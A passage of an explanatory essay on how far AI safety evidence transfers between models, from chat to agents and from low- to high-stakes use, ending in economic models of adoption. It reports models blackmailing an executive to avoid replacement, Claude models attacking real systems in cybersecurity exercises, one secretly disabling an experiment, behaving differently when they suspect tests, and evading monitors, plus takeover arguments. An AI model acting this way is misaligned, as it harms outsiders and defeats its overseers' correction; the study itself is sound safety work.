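The best evidence for transfer from chat to agents also comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior largely to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools. That training had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat.

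The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system behaved well in a similar dilemma. Misbehavior in the test scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

They then got the same improvement from conversations in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and Claude advises them. These conversations contained no examples of agents, and 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the agent scenarios. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not revise each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, 19 percent of the misbehavior tests still ended badly.

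So chat training can carry over to agents if it teaches reasons as well as refusals. Training on scenarios close to the test carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. Kutasov and colleagues also added unnecessary tools and more varied instructions to ordinary chat exercises, which led to a small but significant further improvement in the agent scenarios.

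Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training a model on documents explaining its principles can shape what it learns from later examples. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents explaining different principles. This looks inconsistent with Jose and Stastny's failure, since they also trained a model on documents in advance. They think the results differ because training on documents can create a new association but does not easily replace an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

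Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's methods on Anthropic's models, mostly the smaller ones, and do not claim that the methods prevent reward hacking. New failures have also appeared since Anthropic largely fixed the blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six developers into simulated jobs and kept adjusting the scenarios until something went wrong. One model secretly disabled an experiment it objected to, and another helped a company founder hide a payment from investors. Because the researchers were searching for failures, their results are evidence that such failures exist but not that they are common.

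Real incidents were a harder test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, came after Anthropic adopted the improved safety training.

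Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. The company had seen milder forms, though, and its earlier reports described models taking reckless shortcuts and explaining away inconvenient evidence. Minor events should be most informative when they involve the same type of hazard as major ones, as these did. But nobody had tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

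In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that this improvement may not hold outside a simulation. Even if it does, a model that attacks outsiders in about three of ten such exercises would not be safe if someone mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

### Testing the next model on old conversations

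Past use can also help a company predict how its next model will behave. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI gives a new model requests from real past conversations, counts how often it misbehaves, and forecasts the rate after release from that. According to The Decoder, the company tried this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from real use.

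*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares simulation with the obvious alternative of assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Real requests also look less like tests, so the model is less likely to behave unusually well.

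OpenAI's argument needs this kind of transfer between model generations, and the company checked it against what happened later. The method works because people's requests change less than the models do, but a company that has never offered a payment agent has no past payment requests to replay. OpenAI reports that the method also works for difficult agent tasks involving tools, though it still requires records of similar tasks.

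Another OpenAI method finds problems that nobody has thought to count. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses AI models to read users' responses and work out what went wrong. This suits chat, where a dissatisfied user often complains in the next message. An agent that works alone for a day gets few such complaints, and the people it harms may not be its users.

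Other organizations can make only limited use of these methods because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private and outside evaluators generally cannot see them. OpenAI has examined whether a public collection of conversations could be used instead. Until there is a good substitute, the firm with the most users will have the best evidence about its own safety.

### Which lessons carried over best

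| Type of lesson | From one model to the next | From chat to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Release procedures | Well | Well, when staff use them |
| Monitoring tools | Well for familiar uses | Only after redesign for long tasks |
| Misuse patterns | Little direct evidence | Well where the harmful act is the same |
| Trained behavior | Better with each generation in some tests | Partly, and better when training explains reasons |

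Release procedures carried over best. OpenAI used similar means to deal with a flattering chatbot and an agent that left its test environment, although the two failures had almost nothing in common. Limiting access, pausing and returning to an earlier version do not require anyone to know in advance how a system will fail, so the same measures may help with different failures. This judgment rests on a few cases that OpenAI described itself, and the alert of June 27 shows that a company can have the procedure and not use it. Returning to an earlier model also can't retrieve what an agent has already sent.

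Monitoring tools carried over, but they needed more work. OpenAI's checks on single actions were not enough for long tasks, so it built a monitor for whole sequences of actions. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, would reliably have caught behavior like that in its incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were not real. Searches of old records also have to be broad enough. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million found no others as serious.

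Knowledge of how people misuse AI can also protect against reckless behavior by the AI itself. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth, all from exercises run without filters to block cyberattacks. The filters it supplies with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped them. An attack chosen by a reckless model looks much like one requested by a criminal, so the same filter can catch both. This knowledge helps less when the harm takes another form. OpenAI's tests for malicious use could not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, because the users had done nothing wrong.

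Trained behavior was the least dependable, and remedies for it also worked better in some models than in others. Gupta and colleagues added the same kind of safety reminder to the instructions of all five models they tested. It reduced the share of refused requests that became unsafe actions from 25 to 3 percent in Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25 to 23 percent in Mistral 7B.

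## AI systems that behave differently when more is at stake

Unlike an engine or a memory chip, a capable AI model may detect whether its actions have real consequences and act differently when they do. If so, even a long record of good behavior in low-stakes deployments may be a poor guide to how it will behave in high-stakes ones.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, compares testing AI with testing cars. Car makers crash test cars and have people drive new models where there is little traffic. A steering fault will probably show up there, and the worst outcome is usually a handful of accidents followed by a recall. Karnofsky gives four reasons why AI safety may not work this way. An AI system that seems to behave well may only have learned to hide its misbehavior. A system that does behave well while people control it may stop once it could take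 control itself, like King Lear's daughters, who flattered him until he gave up his throne. Weak systems may not yet show the behavior researchers most need to study, and systems far more capable than people may differ from them in ways nobody can foresee.

The King Lear problem is the most relevant to low-stakes deployment. Karnofsky's closest engineering parallel is Volkswagen, which programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could expose this by testing cars on the road, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to overpower people to see whether it tries.

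### First critical tries

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, on this difficulty. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers must make an AI safe before it can kill them, and that its safety must carry over to conditions where it can. They compare this to testing a co-worker as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. The townspeople can still throw him out and he has no army, so his good behavior is little evidence of what he would do if he had one.

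Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power, to see how it behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only tests systems weak enough to be fooled. They add that being told about a weapon differs from having built one and understanding it in detail. Any conclusion about the stronger system would depend on a theory of how AI minds change as they improve, and nobody could test that theory beforehand. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, even if they get no smarter in between, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

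The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more careful version in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He defines the first critical try as the first time AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. A single AI system might have this advantage, or several might have it if they coordinated. Many systems could also disempower people by seeking power separately, at about the same time or over a longer period. People have the best chance of stopping attempts spread over a longer period, because they have time to notice and correct each one.

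Carlsmith also shows that irreversibility alone is little reason for concern. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water cannot learn from the mistake if it contains a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that this hardly matters. And people landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practiced in less dangerous settings that were similar enough. The concern must be that no low-stakes setting is similar enough to the dangerous one for experience to transfer. Even Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, though he doubts that it will be enough.

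The argument has three premises: the model must have a motive to behave differently when the stakes are high, it must be able to recognize when they are, and the resulting failure must be impossible to undo. Recognizing a test does no harm if the model has no such motive. A model with bad motives that couldn't tell when the stakes were high would reveal those motives in low-stakes tests too. And if developers survive the first serious failure and remain in control, they can learn from it, as the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island.

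The full version of this argument rarely applies to a bank or a hospital. Deaths caused by an agent's error can't be reversed, but other hospitals can still learn from them. In such settings, a motive to behave differently when the stakes are high and the ability to recognize high stakes are enough to make a clean low-stakes record misleading. They also undermine the 3/n bound on the failure rate, which assumes that past and future uses are of the same kind.

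In a later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls the central challenge "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers must predict how an AI will behave in situations that are too dangerous to test, based on its behavior in situations that are safe to test. Such predictions can be easy in principle. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Predicting an AI's behavior is harder because developers may misjudge even the behavior they see, can't fully inspect how a model reaches its decisions, and may face a model that is trying to mislead them. Fewer tests are safe as models become more capable. An AI that was extremely good at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

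Carlsmith also sees a large advantage for developers. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments on people, while AI researchers can test a model in a vast number of safe situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each round of training. These tests could reveal what triggers bad behavior even if nobody understands the model's internals.

### Blackmail in tests that looked real

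The blackmail experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) provide evidence about both motive and recognition. Each of 16 models played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns that the company will replace it later that day and that Kyle, the executive responsible, is having an affair. The researchers closed off gentler options, for example by implying that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind.

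They then varied the model's motive for blackmail. In some runs, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy and also faced replacement. In others, it faced replacement by a model with the same goals, or faced neither a goal conflict nor the threat of replacement. The table shows how often each of four models attempted blackmail, as a percentage of 100 runs.

| Model | Conflicting goal and replacement | Replacement only | Neither |
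|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | about 0 | 0 |

Ordinary low-stakes deployment resembles the last column, because a chatbot that drafts letters rarely has anything to gain from blackmail. A developer who had only the runs in that column would have seen no blackmail from any of the four models and could not have distinguished GPT-4.1 from Claude Opus 4.

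Researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it could be in either an evaluation or a real deployment and asked it to decide which before acting. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4 percent of 500 runs and that it was a test in 64.8 percent. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called tests.

By these figures, the model resorted to blackmail in about 19 percent of the runs in which it said whether it thought the situation was a test or real. If it had called all of those runs tests, and behaved as it did in the runs it actually called tests, the rate would have dropped to 6.5 percent with no change in how it behaved when it thought the situation was real. A falling rate of misbehavior in tests can therefore mean that models are behaving better or that they are recognizing more of the tests.

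The model chose the labels itself, which weakens the comparison. It may have been more likely to call the situation a test in runs where it was already heading towards a refusal. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. Asking the question also seems to have changed the model's behavior, since even 55 percent is far below the rates in the table.

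The scenarios were also artificial. The researchers cautioned that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", while real deployments usually offer other options (Fortune, 2025). When they published the study, they knew of no case of such behavior in real use. The study shows that a motive can be enough to make a capable model blackmail someone, but it doesn't show how often models have such a motive in real deployments.

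### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A stronger experiment would change the evidence a model sees and keep everything else the same. Anthropic did this with records of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, edited what it could see, and checked whether it continued.

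In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued its attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown single pieces of the evidence without the exercise's history, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

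Anthropic first reported that the models attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It later regretted basing such a strong claim on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

In the blackmail study, the model behaved better when it called the situation a test, but in the cybersecurity exercises, calling the situation a simulation gave the model a reason to attack. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias a safety record in either direction. A model may be more careful than usual if it thinks someone is judging it, and less careful if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Long practice in harmless exercises might make a model more likely to wrongly assume that nobody can get hurt, although Anthropic found no single cause for this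 mistake in its training.

These incidents are also evidence against the King Lear problem in current models. Mythos 5 stopped once it had clear proof that its actions were real. An internal research model had concluded that it was on a complete replica of the internet, and it stopped when it realized it was on the real one, though in most reruns it kept attacking. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond its task or trying to escape oversight.

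Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident can't establish how newer models would behave in a real environment. Whenever they took harmful actions, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real environment, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

Checking what a model writes about being tested catches only some of the cases in which it is aware of the test. Evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, showed that models do not always write down all of their reasoning. In its 2026 audits, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in some runs. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model never mentioned being evaluated, but considers this far from enough to rule out unexpressed awareness.

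### Experiments that vary the stakes

Some 2026 experiments vary the stakes directly. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models decide whether to launch a system in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. Each model could inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how severe it would be, how much the inspection cost, and how easy the evidence was to find, and ran each model five times on each of the resulting 900 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model inspected the evidence when the prompt offered a safety report directly.

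| Model | All cases | Negligible severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48 | 15 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68 | 39 | close to 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 51 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96 | 85 | close to 100 |

All four models became more careful as the possible harm grew. In trivial cases, o3 skipped 85 percent of inspections, so someone who had seen only those cases would have badly underestimated how often it checked when lives might be at risk. This is the opposite of the King Lear problem, and it means that a low-stakes record can also be too pessimistic.

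The models' explanations were less reliable than their choices. The models mostly described their decisions as calculations of expected value, which can be checked against the scoring. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one scored zero. If every undetected problem led to a failure, an inspection changed the expected score by 150p − c points, where p is the probability of a problem and c is the number of points deducted for inspecting. With a 30-point deduction, inspecting lowers the expected score by 15 points when p is 10 percent and raises it by 75 when p is 70 percent. Yet raising p from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect, although it did not change the score.

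The models also inspected less often when inspecting carried a penalty. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models inspected every time when there was no penalty and nobody had to act on the result. With a 60-point penalty, the rate fell to between 18 percent for o3 and 72 percent for Opus 4.8. Tafveez chose some of these scenarios because models had often skipped inspections in them, so the rates are not typical. A developer should still expect an agent to check less if checking slows it down or uses up its budget.

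Another limit is that Tafveez's models got the severity from the prompt. A model that checks its work only when it recognizes high stakes would probably not check the police summary that Relins and Birks describe, because the summary looks like routine paperwork.

Newer models may distinguish less between low and high stakes than older ones did, at least in some value judgments. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave models dilemmas such as whether to write an impulsive resignation letter at the user's request. Averaged over six model families, the oldest versions put the user's autonomy first in about 33 percent of low-stakes choices and 11 percent of high-stakes ones. The newest did so in about 10 percent of both. The samples were small, and the study measured choices between values, not safe conduct. If safety behavior changed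 in the same way, low-stakes behavior would better predict high-stakes behavior, but users would face unnecessary caution in everyday tasks.

In all of these experiments, the stakes were only words in a prompt. A model trained to look responsible might inspect more when the prompt includes "high severity" because it predicts that a grader will reward caution. Making the prompts more dramatic wouldn't help researchers distinguish this from real caution. They could compare how often agents check their work in real jobs where a mistake costs $10 and in jobs where it costs $10,000, but a $10,000 mistake is still far from a catastrophe.

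### Whether the problem appears early

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares draw too sharp a line between the periods before and after AI could take over. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that AI improves continuously and that different skills pass human level at different times. Barak expects developers to give a series of models more responsibility step by step, like a worker who rises from intern to manager, rather than go straight from a mock dictator to a real one. Many of those models will have real power, and he finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects increasingly large failures long before any model could take over, so people would have "had many shots and missed them all" if they ultimately failed.

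Yudkowsky answered in the discussion below Barak's essay that continuous progress "does not change the need to generalize across them", meaning across the gap between failures people can learn from and failures that kill them. He is right that small steps don't remove the gap, but they could make it easier to cross, as intermediate technologies do in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model. Another participant had told Yudkowsky that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show a high risk of failure.

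A third participant described a case in which developers would learn very little from increasing ability in small steps. In this case, models above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study scheming only in models too weak to hide it, and would have to extrapolate to more capable ones. Even if developers released ten models between those two levels and all ten had reassuring records, they would learn almost nothing about the models' motives.

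The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits Barak's prediction. Models attempted blackmail in fictional scenarios and took reckless shortcuts in tests before any of them attacked real systems, and OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions where staff could see it. These failures grew larger, and developers learned from them. But the third participant's scenario would also begin this way, before models became able to hide. If visible failures stop, developers will need other evidence that they have fixed the cause, such as a model's internal activity.

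Barak's reply also depends on how developers respond to the failures, which he concedes they might "explain away." One commenter complained that developers already apply one-off patches without fixing the underlying problem. NASA made a similar mistake with the loose insulation on Atlantis.

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, however, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that little evidence so far rules out alignment being as difficult as the Apollo program. The two sides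 disagree about how much researchers can learn about later models from current ones, which cannot yet take over.

Another answer to the argument is to keep failures reversible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making safeguards that catch and correct a misaligned model a top priority, even if nobody can guarantee that a model is aligned in the first place. Carlsmith similarly wants the rest of the world to remain strong enough that no single AI system could take over. Either measure could work even if a model had bad motives and recognized every test.

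Yudkowsky's example of the Viking 1 lander shows how such a plan can fail. NASA's engineers built the lander to accept new software by radio from Earth. In 1982, six years after it reached Mars, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. NASA permanently lost contact and so could not send a correction. Developers who rely on correction therefore need to protect their monitors, shutdown controls and backups from the AI system more carefully than anything else, and keep at least one of them independent of the rest.

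### Making tests harder to recognize

If models recognize tests because tests look artificial, developers can build tests from real use, as OpenAI does by replaying old conversations. This is a good way to make tests harder to recognize, and it works even if nobody knows a model's motives.

Realistic tests may also improve behavior outside them. A calculating model that suspects any opportunity might be a test has a reason to behave well in all of them. Suppose it would gain G by misbehaving for real and lose L if it turned out to be a test. It does better to behave well when the probability of a test is above

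G / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, a 50 percent chance of a test is enough to deter the system. If G is 99 times L, the chance has to be above 99 percent. The possibility of a test therefore deters less as the temptation grows, unless the developer can increase the loss to match. Most misbehavior seen so far looks less calculated than this, so the formula describes the case that worries Yudkowsky rather than a typical model.

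Tests built from past use can't include opportunities that no user ever gave the model, such as a chance to seize control of a power grid. Developers have to invent such situations, and the more capable the model, the more details they have to get right. More realistic tests would also have helped little with Mythos 5, which was on the real internet and still called it a simulation. To address that problem, developers could train agents to treat every system as real unless someone they can verify has authorized an attack on it.

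### Whether high-risk sectors will wait

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have much more time than Yudkowsky does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they analyze highly consequential tasks separately and argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the wider adoption of those products. A laboratory can train a new model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to change its systems, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators.

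Poor reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models work less dependably in practice than their benchmark results suggest, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. Prospect reports that they have studied hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and that these systems often fail in real use. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads. On this view, organizations will demand more evidence when they have more to lose, so they will not give AI dangerous responsibilities merely because it did well at easy work.

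*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, but agrees with them about the reliability gap and slow adoption in safety-critical fields. Such caution can work, as it did when the FAA approved twin-engine jets for progressively longer ocean routes. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Barak sees some truth in the idea that people will pay for more safety as AI takes on more critical work. But he warns that markets and technical work both take time to adapt, and that AI may improve faster than either.

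Slow adoption mainly weakens the premise that failures are irreversible. If a hospital gives an agent one new permission at a time, its staff have more chances to notice a problem while they can still correct it. But slow adoption doesn't remove a model's motives or stop it from recognizing a trial. A cautious buyer may even make recognition easier by running a long, formal trial that looks nothing like the later job. Ordinary reliability testing works better for sepsis predictors, which make the same errors no matter who is watching, than for an agent that can work out why it is being watched.

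AI can also reach high-stakes settings before cautious sectors adopt it, which is a larger gap in the reply. The four Claude incidents happened during safety testing, so no hospital, bank or regulator had to approve anything. AI companies also use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, often for AI research, which Stix and colleagues count as a high-stakes context. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for hospitals and airlines, which already have strict rules and customers who can refuse to buy. It is weakest inside AI companies, where the developer is also the user and decides how much evidence is enough.

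## How fast and in what order to deploy when transfer is partial

A company must decide when to begin high-stakes uses, and which to try first, without knowing how well its low-stakes experience transfers. Economists have modeled this decision for AI since 2023. Their answers range from waiting decades to adopting AI everywhere immediately, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn that a technology is dangerous.

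### Waiting for bad news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will reveal it at an unknown date, and every sector using the technology will start to suffer damage. Only some of those sectors will be able to switch back.

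Let μ be the probability that the danger exists. Each year without a disaster lowers it, and after t such years it is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger would reveal itself, and e^(−λt) is the chance that a real danger would stay hidden for t years. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 0.2 and λ is 0.05, so a real danger takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 quiet years μ is 0.08, and after 40 it is 0.03.

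A sector that switches to the new technology produces more every year, but it might be unable to switch back when a disaster happens. Its expected loss per year is the chance of a disaster that year, times the chance that it can't switch back, times what it would then lose. At μ = 0.2, with a 50% chance of being stuck, the two chances multiply to 0.005, so a sector that gains 1 a year should switch only if it would lose less than 200 by being stuck. Sectors where the technology can do little harm meet this condition first. The limit rises to 400 when μ falls to 0.1, and to 800 when it falls to 0.05. Because each halving of μ doubles the limit, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates.

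The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to their example, in which the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that the danger exists | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
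| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after the early years, but only if the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes the possible disaster grow faster. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

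The dates are only illustrative. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so part of the early delay is the wait for it to become useful. A technology that is already better would start to spread sooner.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports the order that advocates of iterative deployment recommend, but for a different reason. In the model, low-stakes uses come first because a disaster would do less damage there, and these uses provide no information about the risk. The rate λ doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so μ would fall just as fast if nobody used it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption as a simplification, since people can recognize many misuses without wide adoption. They leave learning from early use to future research.

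### Finding out through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that a danger shows itself only when people use the technology. His model has two periods, and society chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first. Call this share x. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if the danger is real, damage d, which is larger than b. A real danger reveals itself during the first period with probability x. If no bad news arrives, the probability that the danger exists falls to

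μ(1 − x) / (μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ)

This is Acemoglu and Lensman's formula with 1 − x in place of e^(−λt), so use now does what time did before.

Suppose that society can abandon AI as soon as it proves harmful. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

on average. The first part, b − μd, is the expected result of the first period. The rest is the benefit of the second period, which society enjoys only if AI turns out to be safe, multiplied by δ, the weight of the future relative to the present. The total is at least zero when

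μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans's conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who ignored learning would adopt AI only if μ was below 0.25. A planner who counted the value of learning would accept any μ up to 0.39. (The minus sign would have raised this limit to 0.61.) At μ = 0.3, the first period loses 0.2 on average, but the second is worth 0.63 because society keeps using AI only if it has proved safe. Rapid adoption can therefore be right even when it is expected to cause a loss in the first period.

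The conclusion changes if society can't reverse adoption. With the same numbers and μ = 0.2, the best first-period adoption falls from 100 percent to about 69 percent, because sectors that had already switched couldn't switch back after bad news. Even then, a pessimistic planner (μ = 0.26) who can learn from use should adopt AI in about 47 percent of cases, while one who expected to learn nothing would avoid it altogether. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style essay, Gans expected some of AI's consequences to be hard to reverse and recommended small-scale experiments rather than a pause.

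Gans calls AI adoption reversible if society can stop using AI, even if it can't undo the damage already done. When the stakes are higher, with d at 1,000 instead of 4, full adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below about 0.002, even though society could still abandon AI after one period. His case for speed is therefore strongest for low-stakes uses, where society can tolerate one bad period.

Gans also argues that laboratory tests work well in place of real use if the process under study is the same in the laboratory as in the market, which is why regulators can test drugs and building materials in advance. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to AI over time. A short test of a homework helper might show that it explains algebra correctly, but not whether pupils stop trying to solve problems themselves.

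### When only part of the signal carries over

Neither model allows for partial transfer. In Gans's model, a single unknown governs every use, so a period without incident in one use is equally reassuring about all the others. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results would be the same if each sector faced its own disaster, but only because the probability of each disaster would still fall at the same rate over time. In both models, a year of chatbot use without incident gives as much confidence about power grids as about chatbots.

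A small extension of Gans's formula, which appears in neither paper, shows how much depends on this. Let k be the share of the signal that bears on high-stakes use. If the high-stakes danger is real, low-stakes use now reveals it with probability kx instead of x, and a quiet period lowers μ to

μ(1 − kx) / (μ(1 − kx) + 1 − μ)

If μ, the probability of danger, starts at 0.2 and low-stakes adoption is 0.9, quiet use lowers μ to 0.02 when the whole signal carries over, but only to 0.17 when a fifth does. If the damage from high-stakes use would be 20 times the benefit, that use is worthwhile only when μ is below 0.05. A company that assumed full transfer would therefore go ahead, even if only a fifth of the signal carried over and μ was more than three times the acceptable level. Even if k, the share that carries over, were as high as 0.70, Benkard's estimate for two versions of the same airliner,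 μ would be 0.085 and the company should wait.

More low-stakes use might lower μ a lot or hardly at all. If each further period gives the danger a fresh chance to appear, μ keeps falling, and 12 quiet periods lower it as much as one would with full transfer. But four-fifths of the possible dangers might be impossible to see in low-stakes use, because a chatbot can't move money or open a valve. In that case μ never falls below 0.167, a limit much like the floor in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model. After the first quiet period μ is 0.17 in both cases, so a company can't tell from μ alone whether to continue. It has to work out which failures its low-stakes deployments could have revealed.

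Partial transfer also changes the best order of deployment. Starting with the least harmful use makes sense if all uses are equally informative, which they rarely are. Suppose a company is preparing a payment agent for a bank. It could first deploy a chatbot (k = 0.05) or an agent that can't pay out more than $50 at a time (k = 0.6). Even if the limited agent does three times as much harm as the chatbot, it provides four times as much information per unit of harm. The company should look for the least harmful use in which the same failure can occur, as the FAA did when it used flights two hours from an airport to prepare for flights three hours away.

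Waiting is also less useful than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. If bankers can learn about payment agents only from payment agents, they will learn nothing from ten years without them. Someone eventually has to try the agent in a bank, and can only choose how small to make the trial.

### Trials with a limited group

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this choice in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Like Altman, they think some learning requires users, but in their model a developer can first release a system to a limited group and then decide whether to release it to everyone else.

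Small trials are more valuable here than in Gans's model, where a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance of discovering a danger. Guerreiro and colleagues set the chance that a trial produces information at

(n / κ)^a

where n is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number at which information is certain, and a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, a trial with a hundredth of κ has a 10 percent chance of producing information, and a trial with a quarter of κ has a 50 percent chance. The harm to other people grows only in proportion to the number of users, so the first few users provide the most information for the least harm.

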